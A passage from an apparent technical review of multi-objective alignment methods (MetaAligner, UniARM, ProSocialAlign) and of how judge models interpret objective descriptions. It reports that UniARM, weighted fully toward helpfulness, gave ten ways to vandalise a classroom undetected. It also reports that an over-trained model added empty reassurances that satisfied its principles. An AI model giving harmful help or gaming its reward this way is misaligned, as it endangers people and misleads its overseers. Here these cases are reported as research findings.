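Six new objectives were added one at a time to the prompt for correcting Llama-2-Chat-70B's answers to 2,700 queries. With the 7-billion-parameter corrector, the win rate rose by 25.2 points for specificity, 14.5 for factuality and 17.5 for readability. With all ten objectives in the prompt, the corrected answers averaged 14.3 points above the originals on the six new objectives.

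Larger correctors did much better on the new objectives. The average win rate was 48.5 per cent with the 7-billion-parameter corrector and 61.3 per cent with the 13-billion-parameter one. The smallest corrector gained little on most of the new objectives, and only the largest handled length well. Win rates were generally still higher on the four trained objectives than on the new ones.

Improving performance on one objective sometimes lowered it on another. When Yang and colleagues added fairness, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter correctors produced answers that were fairer but less readable and less factual. A fair answer has to cover more viewpoints, which probably makes it longer and harder to follow, and each extra viewpoint could introduce an error. The prompt lists objectives without weights, so the company could not tell the corrector that readability matters more. It could only leave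 fairness out or reword the description.

Some of the new objectives are close to the trained ones. Avoiding invented statements is roughly what "truthful" meant in training, and specific answers tend to be helpful. Readability and length are better tests of generalisation, because a truthful, helpful answer can be long and technical. In a separate test, correcting answers only for instruction following also raised their scores for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, so the named objective controls only part of what changes.

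The larger problem is that GPT-4 judged the answers using the same one-sentence description that MetaAligner received, and GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels for UltraFeedback. The result shows that the two models use compatible standards for "readable", but not that people find the answers easier to read, and Yang and colleagues report no human check. For this objective, a readability formula would have been an easy additional check, since a real gain in readability should usually lower the grade level it assigns.

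### Steering a frozen model with UniARM

MetaAligner waits for a complete answer. A developer can also leave the main model's weights alone and change its next-word probabilities during generation. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, do this with a second language model that acts as a reward model for individual tokens. At each step, the two models' probabilities combine as

$$\tilde{\pi}(y_t) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t)\; \pi_{\text{reward}}(y_t \mid o')^{1/\beta}$$

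where $o'$ represents the developer's chosen mixture of objectives. Suppose the main model gives a technical word a probability of 0.6 and a plain one 0.4, while the reward model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, the products are 0.12 and 0.32, so the plain word's share rises to 73 per cent. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exponent is 10 and the plain word becomes almost certain.

The reward model trains on preference pairs with a loss much like DPO's, but without a reference model. To represent the mixture, Xie and colleagues turn each objective's description into a vector $o_i$ and average the vectors with the chosen weights: $o' = \sum_i \alpha_i o_i$. A small network converts $o'$ into a scale $\gamma$ and a shift $\eta$ for the reward model's internal features $h$:

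$$\tilde{h} = (1 + \gamma)\, h + \eta$$

All objectives share the same features, and the weights only adjust those features. An earlier method, PARM, also uses one reward model but gives each objective some parameters of its own. At generation time, the developer can change the weights $\alpha_i$ and the strength $\beta$ without retraining.

In the safety experiment, the main model was the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca and the objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness. UniARM's hypervolume was 129.2, compared with 109.0 for PARM and 97.7 for GenARM, which trains a separate reward model for each objective. The same small reward model could also steer the 65-billion-parameter Alpaca. Hypervolume then rose only about 2 per cent, to 131.8, so the reward model seems to determine most of the result by this measure.

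Steering also requires extra computation during generation, because both models process every token. In an experiment with three objectives, generating 128 tokens took 8.7 seconds with UniARM or PARM and 18.6 seconds with GenARM's three reward models.

UniARM still needs a label for every training objective. Xie and colleagues took about 8,000 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, replaced the human labels with those of two public reward models, and scored the results with the same models. The descriptions only specify which mixture the reward model should apply and don't replace any of these labels.

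Unlike MetaAligner, UniARM probably could not accept a new description. With two objectives, every mixture used in training lies on the line between their two vectors. The vector for "easy to read" would lie off that line, where the network has had no training. Arbitrary vectors might have worked as well as the descriptions. Xie and colleagues tested only objectives that UniARM had been trained on.

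Adjustable weights also let whoever sets them turn off safety. With all the weight on helpfulness, UniARM responded to a question about how to vandalise a classroom with ten suggestions for doing it without getting caught. This answer scored 14.4 for helpfulness and −44.3 for harmlessness. With equal weights, UniARM advised against vandalism but then suggested graffiti. It stopped offering ways to cause damage only when harmlessness had the larger weight. A developer who lets users adjust the weights would therefore need to set a minimum for harmlessness.

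### ProSocialAlign: removing harm, then adding tone

In *ProSocialAlign*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) apply similar steering to conversations with distressed or at-risk users, where a bare refusal may be safe but unkind. They chose five attributes: sensitivity, empathy, a non-judgmental tone, truthfulness and helpfulness.

Before steering, they change the main model's weights directly. They fine-tune a copy of it on harmful questions and answers, so that it becomes worse, and subtract the original weights from the new ones. The difference is a "harm vector". They keep only its largest components, $H'$, and move the original model the other way:

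$$\theta' = \theta - \lambda H'$$

If a parameter went from 0.50 to 0.58 in the harmful copy and $\lambda$ is 0.5, its new value is 0.46. The main model needs no training run, but someone has to train the harmful copy and have access to the weights.

Subtracting a vector makes harmful text less likely on average, but it doesn't guarantee the hard constraint that Banerjee and colleagues describe, which would rule out harmful text before the other attributes count. The model still gives every token some probability, and the steering step can make harmful text more likely again. The measured effect also depended on the model. Attacks on Llama 3 rarely succeeded even before the subtraction, while attacks on Mistral still succeeded fairly often after it. Adding the steering step gave the lowest attack success rate on both models.

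The steering uses a reward model with PARM's design, trained on 23,500 prompts with two responses each. When the gradients for two attributes conflict, the method removes the conflicting part of each. For example, if one gradient is (1, 0) and another is (−1, 1), the first becomes (0.5, 0.5), which no longer conflicts with the second.

The written definitions of the attributes are used to produce the labels. One language model scored empathy and sensitivity, another scored truthfulness and judgmental tone, and a public reward model scored helpfulness. Pairs with nearly equal scores did not count, which avoids the problem in MetaAligner's travel example. To set the weights for each subject, GPT-4o proposed three sets of weights per question, and annotators picked one. Truthfulness received a weight of 0.42 for misinformation and 0.29 for harassment.

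The main measure, the mean inner product, is the weighted sum of an answer's attribute scores, averaged over the answers. With Llama 3, ProSocialAlign scored 0.829 on ProsocialBench, a test set that Banerjee and colleagues built, and a prompt that stated the weights scored 0.693. The same scorers had labelled the training data. With Mistral, a variant that combined the gradients differently did better than ProSocialAlign on three of the five test sets, which contradicts the paper's claim that ProSocialAlign leads on all of them.

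This measure doesn't show that a model responds to the weights either, because a model that ignored them but scored well on every attribute would still get a high result. Xie and colleagues used the same measure for UniARM, alongside hypervolume.

Truthfulness can be partly checked with an outside benchmark. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with a misconception, Llama 3 scored 63.9 per cent both with and without ProSocialAlign. The steering didn't lower the score, but training on a model's ratings of truthfulness also didn't make the answers more accurate.

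Banerjee and colleagues had five annotators compare three anonymous answers to each of 100 queries. By majority vote, ProSocialAlign's answer won on 87 per cent of the queries, compared with 10 per cent for a version trained on the summed losses and steered without the harm vector, and 3 per cent for the prompt. This is the best evidence in the paper, because the annotators had no part in the scoring models. However, ProSocialAlign's answer is the longest in all three examples the paper prints, so part of the preference could be for length. The annotators' agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

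### Whose reading of the description?

The main objection to all these methods is that a description leaves the labelling problem to the model that interprets it. "Easy for a ten-year-old" could mean using short words, giving a familiar example or leaving out the difficult part. If the judge model interprets it as the last of these, training will produce simple but incomplete answers, and the same judge will rate them highly. Bai and colleagues saw a version of this when they trained for too long. Their model began adding stock reassurances that satisfied the principles without helping anyone.

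One way to check a judge model is to measure its agreement with people before training. In HealthBench, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) had doctors write the criteria and then judge whether responses met them. GPT-4.1's judgments matched the doctors' with an F1 score of 0.71, about as well as the doctors matched one another. When people disagree about an objective, a judge can hardly agree with them more than they agree among themselves.

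A single agreement figure can still hide poor results on close pairs. If 80 per cent of the company's test pairs are obvious, a judge that gets all of those right and picks at random on the rest will agree with people 90 per cent of the time. Close pairs matter later in training, when the model no longer writes obviously unsuitable answers. The company should therefore check them separately, and repeat the check on answers from the trained model.

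Using several judges helps if their mistakes are independent. Three judges that are each right 80 per cent of the time would be right about 90 per cent of the time by majority vote. But language models are trained on similar text and often on one another's output, so they may share a misreading, and a vote can't correct an error that most of the judges make. Banerjee and colleagues used several scorers, but only one for each attribute. A formula or a few human ratings would add more independent information than another language model.

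Narrower criteria leave less room for interpretation. The company could replace its sentence with "no sentence has more than 15 words", "the answer explains every technical term" and "the answer includes an everyday example". A short program can check the first, and people can quickly verify a judge's verdicts on the others. But a model could meet each criterion and still miss the purpose, for instance by including an everyday example unrelated to the question. Someone also has to decide how much each criterion counts, and whether an answer that meets all three but gets the science wrong should receive any reward.
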